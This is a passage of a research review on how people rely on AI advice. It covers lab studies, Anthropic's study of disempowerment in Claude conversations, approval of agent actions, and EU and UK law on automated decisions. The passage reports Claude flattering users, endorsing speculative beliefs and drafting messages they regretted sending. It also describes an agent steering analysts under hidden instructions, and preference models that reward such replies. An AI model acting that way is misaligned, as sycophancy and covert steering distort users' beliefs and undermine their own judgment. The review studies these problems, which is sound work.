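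Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the collapse can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This goes too far, since whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what a person could know at the time, and film trivia seems like something a chatbot would get right. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models failed only on the hardest questions and often got the others right. With a model like that, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would mostly have been better off. Nobody has yet run the experiment with reliable advice.

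The result does establish that people took very little notice of their own ignorance once an answer was on the screen, even when they hadn't asked for it. Many people now get AI advice without asking for it, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. The effect would matter most for questions that a model usually answers correctly but occasionally gets wrong just as fluently.

### Advice on personal and moral choices

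In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants chose which of three tailored advisers to ask about a dilemma. They most often (40% of the time) picked the one that argued from their own values but against their likely decision. For example, someone likely to turn down a promotion because they care most about family might hear that the extra money would help them look after their children. When participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks, such as drafting messages or acting on their behalf, their preference shifted towards the one that shared both their values and their likely decision.

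This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people use advice to test a decision as well as to confirm it. However, the researchers inferred the "opposite" decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may already have been leaning that way. The finding could also be worrying, because an adviser that knows what somebody cares about can argue for almost any course of action in terms that person will accept.

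Feeling understood can make people check recommendations less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that can be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two in three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

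Participants who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, spent less time on the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it contained errors. They were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, if it had asked who would fit the lock and its recommendation followed their preference, they tended not to notice that the installation would come too late. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown this change in behaviour.

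The requirements came from a written brief, and people would presumably remember their own deadline better than an invented one. But the errors were meant to be ones people could catch. In a pilot study with 21 people, only six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a factual error that contradicted the supplied sources, so the main experiment used broken requirements.

Laboratory studies can't show how often reliance on AI advice causes harm in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. By this definition, deferring to an adviser is not a harm in itself, and a person may knowingly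 choose to do it.

Researchers can't see a user's values or later life in a chat log, so the study measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to it. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. In the most serious category, the rates were about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. In a sample of 1.5 million, that is roughly 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations. Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70.

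The rate was highest for relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5%, and close to zero for software development. In cases about beliefs, Claude confirmed speculative theories with replies such as "EXACTLY". In cases about values, it called a partner "toxic" or told users what to put first in a relationship. In cases about actions, it wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, which some users apparently sent word for word. A few later wrote that they regretted sending them and that the message "wasn't me".

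Anthropic stresses in its summary that these users were not passive. They asked what to do or what to write, and mostly accepted the answer without much argument. The company describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, which is fair for a person who asks for a script. But that description is also the one most favourable to the product, and Anthropic built the model, collected the conversations and supplied the rater. The study would be stronger if someone else could repeat it on another company's assistant.

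### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution describes how its models should behave, and the current version dates from January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, so Claude need not teach programming to someone who only wants working code. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its 2025 versions count selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering.

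The Anthropic trial is an awkward case for both documents. The agent stayed honest throughout, but it followed instructions to emphasise one side, which the Model Spec warns against. The preference came from the researchers' hidden instructions, not from the model itself. Ordinary users can't see such instructions either. An online shop or a political party that builds an assistant on someone else's model can write them, and a rule about the model's own agenda does little to prevent that.

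The disempowerment study comes closest to testing whether models follow these rules in practice. Its evidence on reflection is mixed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on a value judgment or a message from Claude, which looks like reliance they did not endorse once they had thought about it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly, so reflection didn't help them.

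This matters for training because developers still rely heavily on human ratings. According to Sharma and colleagues, companies often train a "preference model" to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. They tested one that Anthropic built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, and it did not reliably discourage such replies. A company with a rule in favour of autonomy can therefore accidentally train its assistant against that rule.

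In feedback that users sent to Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them rose, but the company says it can't tell whether its models, its users or the users' choice of what to rate had changed. It also says that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, has been falling from one model generation to the next. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way that conversations distorted users' beliefs, but reducing it wouldn't stop a model from writing a user's break-up message on request.

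In a more direct test, researchers would ask a model questions with two defensible answers, without hidden instructions, and count how often it makes the case for both. They could then ask users to state the best argument for the option they rejected. Someone who can do that has probably made up their own mind, even if they followed the model's advice.

### Approving an agent's next step

An assistant that can act often has to ask permission first, such as when a coding agent is about to delete a file or a shopping agent is about to pay. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption about such work is that people "still make the decisions that matter". The approval step is meant to guarantee this, because the assistant can't take the action until someone approves it.

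Approving an action is very close to accepting a recommendation. In both cases the system has chosen one option and the person accepts or rejects it. On the ten-level scale of automation, accepting a recommendation is level 4 and approving an action is level 5, and the only difference is who carries out the action. So whatever leads people to accept bad advice ought to apply to approvals too, and a 95% approval rate would be as hard to interpret as the Spanish police's 95%.

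Some features of agents probably make their requests harder to reject. Requests arrive mid-task, so refusing one delays half-finished work, and the user usually has to say what the agent should do instead. A caseworker who rejects one of IPIC's recommendations has to do extra work too. Each request also depends on earlier steps. A user who lets an agent send a report is approving the report's conclusion, but may not know which measure of productivity produced it.

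People also face a large number of requests. According to Inc. Russia, a study Anthropic did of its own staff found that by August 2026 their agents were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even an employee outside the technical teams would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. The agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a human reply, which puts pressure on people to answer quickly. Gwern thought this same pressure would push humans out of the process altogether.

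Defenders of approval can answer that users don't have to check every request. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and its user has 50 minutes to review them. If the user checks them all equally, each gets 30 seconds. If the 90 routine requests go through automatically, the other ten get five minutes each, enough to read a short document or look up a payee. Experienced users seem to move in this direction on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks.

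It's a good reply, and it may be enough for payments and deletions. But a user who lets an agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong is no longer using an advisory system. The agent acts unless the person objects, and the person has to notice the problem without being alerted. Anthropic concluded from its research on agents that effective oversight will need new ways to monitor them after release and new ways for people and agents to manage risk together.

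The reply also depends on someone being able to pick out the ten requests that matter. Rules based on the type of action will catch an agent that tries to spend money or delete a database, but they would have caught none of the choices that steered the analysts in Anthropic's trial. Calculating yield per hectare instead of yield per dollar neither deletes data nor spends money, so a sensible filter would let it through as routine.

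## Presenting advice so that people keep judging for themselves

Making people suspicious of all advice is an easy way to get them to accept wrong advice less often, but they will also reject correct advice more often. Helping them judge when to follow advice is much harder. Researchers have tried several approaches, from asking people for their own judgment first to taking the final decision away from them.

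### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare very different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = 0.23).

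The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46, and when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks that one team ran with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need advice are also the least able to tell when to follow it.

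The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents update as new papers appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some entries may be wrong, but the pattern is the same as before.

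### A first judgment before the advice

The simplest change is to hide the advice until the person has recorded an answer, so that it can't anchor their first estimate.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 online workers to forecast how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release. People in one group always made their own forecast first, then saw an algorithm's and could revise theirs. Their forecasts were better than those of people who got no advice, but worse than the algorithm's. When their forecast differed from the algorithm's, they adopted the algorithm's only 31% of the time.

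Their first judgments also became less independent. The algorithm never forecast a risk of zero. People without advice forecast zero in 10.5% of cases, and those forecasts were more accurate than their usual ones. People who saw the algorithm's forecast after every case almost stopped forecasting zero, because they had learned to imitate the algorithm, including this weakness. Judging first protects people from the advice on the current case, but they are still influenced by the advice on the previous 49 cases.

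Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's score doesn't always help, even in the short run. Among the clinicians and students whom Schlicker and colleagues tested, those who judged first were less accurate once the AI had failed completely. The method also adds a decision to every case, and a hurried official can type a guess just to unlock the score. However, the person keeps all of their authority.

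### The label on the advice

People may check a machine's advice less carefully than identical advice from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. A list beside it showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the proposed mark was too harsh (the fair mark was 8), and the others saw only one, so it was too lenient (the fair mark was 2).

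When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label added 0.3 points to the error, an increase of 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The label's effect seemed strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

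This is automation bias in the strict sense, since only the label differed, but it is a small part of the problem. The harsh proposal was three points too low, and teachers corrected only about half of that even when they thought the proposal came from a colleague. Removing the label would therefore leave most of the error in place, and would also hide the proposal's source, which teachers may reasonably want to know.

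Goulas and colleagues' explanation for the effect is less convincing. They attribute much of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague, yet they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's. They collected these ratings after the teachers had given their marks, so the teachers may partly have been justifying those marks.

### Explanations

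An explanation can help people catch a bad recommendation, but it can also make the recommendation more convincing. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one, people gained more from AI when it came with an explanation. That is weaker evidence that explanations help people judge advice than it seems, because people can gain from following a better adviser more often even if, like officer A, they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them.

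*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which people relied too much on recommendations that came with explanations, apparently because they engaged with both only superficially. Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance from two common kinds of explanation, giving similar examples and highlighting the features behind the answer. In the skin cancer data that Berger and colleagues analysed, dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

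Some designers leave out the recommendation and show only the explanation, so that people have to draw their own conclusion. This takes more effort, and the Greek experiment suggests it may not help much. The list of right and wrong answers was enough for teachers to work out the fair mark, but many still stayed near the proposed 5.

### Confidence, warnings and abstention

Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, and Raees and Papangelis also list it among the methods with no effect. Knowing that the AI is 70% sure helps people only if they know whether their own chance of being right is higher or lower than that, and the people who took the film quiz badly misjudged their own chances.

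General warnings may help a little more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who had not been warned. However, noticing that there are errors is easier than catching each one.

An AI can also abstain, giving no advice on some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every question had two good answers, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended one of them. Half of the participants saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice on two questions, while the other half got advice every time. On the last two questions, everyone received advice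 that differed from their first answer, so the acceptance rate there was also the rate at which people switched answers.

| Participants | Accepted when the AI always advised | Accepted when the AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall among less confident people could be due to chance, but the effect clearly differed between the two groups. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Those who got advice every time accepted it in 57% of these cases early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%.

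Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues see this as the reason for the effect, but they estimate that it raised acceptance by only about two percentage points of the 15-point gap. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the accuracy of their first answers did not predict it.

Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment could show whether abstention reduces underreliance but not whether it increases overreliance. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose the questions for abstention at random, whereas a real system would presumably abstain when its advice was likely to be wrong. That would improve the advice people did receive, but people with little confidence would have to handle the hardest cases alone. Earlier studies they cite found that users are often frustrated when an AI refuses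 to answer.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

A more ambitious system would show its advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve the person's answer. Noti and Chen trained a program to do this, using 6,250 forecasts from an earlier experiment. It chose whether to show the algorithm's forecast based on information about the defendant, the forecast itself and the person's first forecast. Noti and Chen compared the program with four other arrangements. The scores in the table are one minus the squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

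| When people saw the algorithm's forecast | Score | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| Always, after a first judgment | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The last arrangement is impossible in practice because it depends on knowing what each defendant went on to do, but it shows that people can beat the algorithm if the advice comes at the right times. The trained program picked the right times in 74% of cases, and its users scored slightly better than people who always saw the advice.

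People were far more likely to follow advice when they got it less often, even when the timing was random. Rare advice may seem more valuable, or people may tire of constant advice. Either way, much of the rise in acceptance had nothing to do with the quality of the advice, so people who get advice rarely will probably follow more of its mistakes too.

The trained program improved people's scores but also changed the kind of errors they made. When forecasts above 30% counted as high risk, its users wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% for people who always saw the advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%. A court that worries mainly about dangerous releases might prefer to always show the advice.

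Buçinca and colleagues vary the kind of help as well as its timing. Their system can show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request, or give none. It learned which to choose from data on 142 people, using reinforcement learning, a method that favours actions that led to good results in past data. It based its choice on the AI's uncertainty and on how much each person enjoys effortful thinking (their "need for cognition", measured by questionnaire).

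The participants chose exercise plans for fictional people, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 15 of 21 questions. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those high in need for cognition got 75% right with the tailored system, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. In that experiment and a second one with 964 people, the version trained for accuracy beat a system that always showed a recommendation with an explanation. The trained version tended to withhold help when the AI was wrong and recommend an answer when the AI was right. A real system could do this only to the extent that it could predict when its advice would be wrong.

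Buçinca and colleagues also trained a version to help people learn the task. It improved learning more than the accuracy version did only for people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. So improving people's own judgment is hard even when designers aim to do it. Offering help on request also worked poorly for people low in need for cognition, because they seldom asked for it.

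Participants trusted the version that worked best for their group more than the system that always gave an answer. They also seemed to enjoy the task slightly more with it, though that difference could be chance. But more trusting participants also tended to accept more wrong advice, so a design people like isn't necessarily safe.

These systems add little time beyond the first judgment, but they take some authority away from the person. Someone who gets no advice doesn't know whether the software agreed with them or expected its advice to do harm. The designer also chooses the system's goal, and a user such as a judge might want to be consulted first. In a 2026 account of the research by Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos says "we can optimize for human happiness".

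### Combining separate judgments by rule

Berger and colleagues avoid the problem of how to present advice by not showing it to anyone. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_{AI}$ the probability that the AI is right. If all their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

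$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

In the first term, the person and the AI are both right. In the second term, only the person is right and the second person agrees with them. In the third term, only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

The table compares this rule with ordinary advice over 1,000 cases, assuming people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. The switch rates come from Berger and colleagues' pooled data and are 34% when the advice is right and 20% when it is wrong.

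| First answers | Cases | Right in the end with advice | Right in the end with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Only the person right | 120 | 96 | 96 |
| Only the AI right | 170 | 58 | 136 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 834 | 912 |

Ordinary advice does worse here than the AI alone, which would get 850 right. The rule does better than both, and it beats advice only in cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right. People stick to their own first answer, and a second person hasn't given one.

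Real errors are not independent, because people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the rule would get about 857 of the 1,000 cases right, which is still better than advice but barely better than the AI.

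Across all ten datasets, the rule was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than people with advice, with gains of 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It lost three, all on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. It was still more accurate overall because it reduces underreliance and the AI was right 77% of the time.

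Berger and colleagues calculated the rule's results by pairing up answers that people had given without advice, so nobody in the study worked under the rule. Officials who know that a colleague will settle any disagreement might take less care over their first answer.

The rule needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. That adds a lot of work for a caseworker's office, but it would save work where two radiologists already read every mammogram. At the 29% rate of disagreement in the example, 1,000 mammograms would need 1,290 readings instead of 2,000. The most experienced staff could serve as tie-breakers, and Berger and colleagues found that the rule helped most when the tie-breakers were good at the task.

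A hospital could also divide the cases so that the AI decides some and doctors decide the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best arrangement would rarely give a case to a radiologist with AI assistance. Nobody could reject the AI's answer in the cases it decided.

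Under Berger and colleagues' rule, every final answer has at least one person behind it, so the AI can't overrule people by itself. But it has the deciding vote whenever the two people would have disagreed. The first person never sees the AI's answer, so they can't reject it, and they can't insist on their own. In the example, a doctor who sees the advice gives up a right answer in 24 of the 1,000 cases. Under the rule, a doctor also loses a right answer in 24 cases, but there the AI and a colleague have outvoted them.

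## Law: when advice counts as a decision

An employer who uses a program to rank 400 applications and reads only the top 30 has let software reject 370 people, even if the contract describes the program as advisory. Several laws impose stricter duties on systems that decide than on systems that advise, so developers and agencies benefit from calling a tool advisory, and each law needs a way to check that label. Some laws rely mainly on how the tool works and what its users are allowed to do, while others consider what users actually do.

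### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

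The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign each automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

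In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU nevertheless held that the score itself could be an automated decision. It reasoned that the concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated, and it affected the woman significantly because banks drew "strongly" on the score. The referring German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

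The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. The judgment closes this gap by treating the production of the score as the decision. A bank clerk's power to ignore the score then makes no difference if clerks hardly ever ignore it.

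The Wisconsin court in Loomis also worried about a "determinative" score, but it checked whether the judge's explanation gave other reasons for the sentence. The CJEU looked at what usually happened to people with low scores, a test that is much harder to pass by writing a good explanation.

SCHUFA could still lawfully produce such scores under one of the exceptions. The German court doubted that German law qualified, because the statute regulates the use of a score but not its calculation.

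A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, objects that it is less clear whether a score can count as a decision, and that the conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding. A score's legal status therefore varies with how lenders use it. If one bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 40%, the same score may be a decision at the first and advice at the second. The agency calculates the score before knowing what either bank will do.

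Like the acceptance rates of officers A and B, the refusal rate doesn't show whether the clerks were influenced by the score or simply agreed with it. Clerks who read the applicants' bank statements may refuse as many low scorers as clerks who look only at the score. A bank could also avoid the rule by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, which would lower the refusal rate without adding any judgment.

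The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a 2025 package of reforms. The Council, which represents national governments, seems to have dropped that amendment from its draft compromise, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The package was still before the Council in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

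### Applying SCHUFA to a prison and a police force

A separate 2016 directive, not the GDPR, governs police and prison work of this kind. It too prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a law authorises them and gives people at least the right to human intervention. Courts do not have to apply the SCHUFA reasoning to VioGén or RisCanvi in the same way, but doing so is a useful exercise.

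RisCanvi's rating resembles a credit score because it estimates what a person will do from how similar people behaved. The Catalan government's best argument would be that the rating isn't solely automated, since psychologists supply the answers and about 100 validators check the result. A prisoner could reply that the validators agree with the program at least 95% of the time. Under SCHUFA, however, the case would depend on what happens to prisoners with bad ratings when they ask for leave or parole. In the earlier illustration, RisCanvi rated 468 of 1,000 prisoners as medium or high risk. The rating would look like a decision if prisons refused leave to 445 of them, and like advice if they refused 250. The department has not published how often prisoners with these ratings are refused leave or parole.

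The case against VioGén is stronger on this point because each risk level comes with set protective measures. A woman with a low score misses out on patrols unless an officer raises it, and officers changed about 5% of scores at most. But in the credit case, the bank didn't know the agency's method. Spain's Interior Ministry runs VioGén and oversees the national police forces that use it, so the gap in protection that worried the CJEU is smaller. A lawyer would probably do better to argue that the police decision is itself solely automated in practice.

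Even if that argument succeeded, Spain could keep using VioGén, because parliament could authorise it by law, with safeguards. A woman with a low score would mainly gain the right to have a person reassess her case, which would help only if that person gathered more information than the first officer did.

### The AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the companies or agencies that develop these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly with systems that give people information or recommendations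 for their decisions.

The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law, but does little about it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. To prove a breach, a regulator might have to show that an official would have decided differently without the bias, which nobody normally records. The Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But in the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled doctors even after 20 hours of training. The Act also doesn't limit the number of cases these people handle, so a caseworker with 60 files may know about automation bias and still have no time to check the system's advice.

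The right to disregard the output could have more effect. Spanish officers seem able to raise a VioGén score but not lower it, which is hard to reconcile with a power to override the system in any situation.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate, so the exception covers the setting in which most of the known wrongful arrests occurred. The check is also weaker if both people only compare photographs, because a close lookalike may fool the second person as easily as the first.

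No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules days before most of them were due to apply. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and some police tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
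| Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already on the market or in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies, so if a provider first sold a credit tool before December 2027, a bank could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 without the provider having to meet the new requirements. The same amendments weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

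A tool can also fall outside the Act altogether. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision-making system meets the Act's definition of AI. A questionnaire with fixed weights might not, even if it decides who gets police protection. Article 22, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

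### The exemption for tools that don't influence decisions

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing someone's creditworthiness and their risk of becoming a victim of crime. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already finished, check for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt, so VioGén and RisCanvi would not qualify if they count as AI.

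Preparatory tasks are the troublesome category. Suppose a program summarises a 90-page benefits file for a caseworker and makes no recommendation. If the summary leaves out the letter from the claimant's doctor, that omission may settle the case. The provider, having never intended the summary to replace the file, could still honestly call this a preparatory task.

The provider makes the first assessment, and classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose. To determine that purpose, the European Commission considers the provider's instructions, contracts and sales material together, so terms of service that forbid a use will not help a company that advertises it. Companies also can't avoid a high-risk classification by dividing one system into several harmless-looking parts. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*,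 the guidelines treat the parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision. Another law firm's summary, Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, describes the exemption as narrow and dependent on the facts.

These precautions are sensible, but they mostly concern what the provider planned and how it presented the product. In the SCHUFA case, the evidence was about what banks did after they received the score. A provider that claims the exemption in good faith may never learn that caseworkers have stopped opening the files. The provider must register the system in an EU database and document its assessment, which national authorities can request. But since the 2026 amendments, the register entry need not summarize why the provider thinks the system is exempt, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful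 claim.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a person's signature alone doesn't stop a decision from counting as solely automated. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The equivalent test for police and prisons, in the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 on *Automated individual decision-making*, came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

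The rewriting also reduced the consequences of failing the test. An organisation no longer needs one of the old exceptions to make a solely automated decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. It has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator, the ICO, describing the new arrangement as "a right of challenge with safeguards", where there had been a prohibition with exceptions.

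On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. In *AI and recruitment*, lawyers at Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary for employers, explains that a decision counts as automated unless a person can influence it before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Software that filters out applicants before anyone sees them clearly fails this test, so the 370 unread applicants would count as having received automated decisions.

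Many employers seem unaware of this. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations on the Use of Automated Decision-Making*. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

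"Meaningful" is a better test than "solely" because it requires someone to consider the quality of the human's part in the decision. Its main weakness is that a person can be thoroughly involved and still defer. A judge who reads every page but is anchored by a risk score has taken a meaningful part by any practical standard. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count, so a government could approve its own procedures. The safeguards mostly help people who know that software made the decision. An employer that wrongly believes a manager's glance counts as meaningful involvement won't tell applicants that they can contest the decision.

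### Older rules for public officials

Long before data protection law existed, English courts were dealing with officials who don't really decide. When Parliament gives a public body a discretion, the body may not "fetter" that discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it ignores the individual case. It also may not hand the decision to somebody else without legal authority.

In a 1970 case, a company called Lavender sought permission to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. A caseworker who always accepts a program's recommendation is in much the same position, although the program, unlike a colleague, has no view of its own.

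Courts allow public bodies to follow policies. In 1970, the House of Lords considered a rule that denied investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost around £20 each. The Lords upheld the department's refusal to give it a grant, since the department could have such a rule as long as it listened to "anyone with something new to say". By this standard, an office may follow a tool in nearly every case if it seriously considers anything people say the tool has missed.

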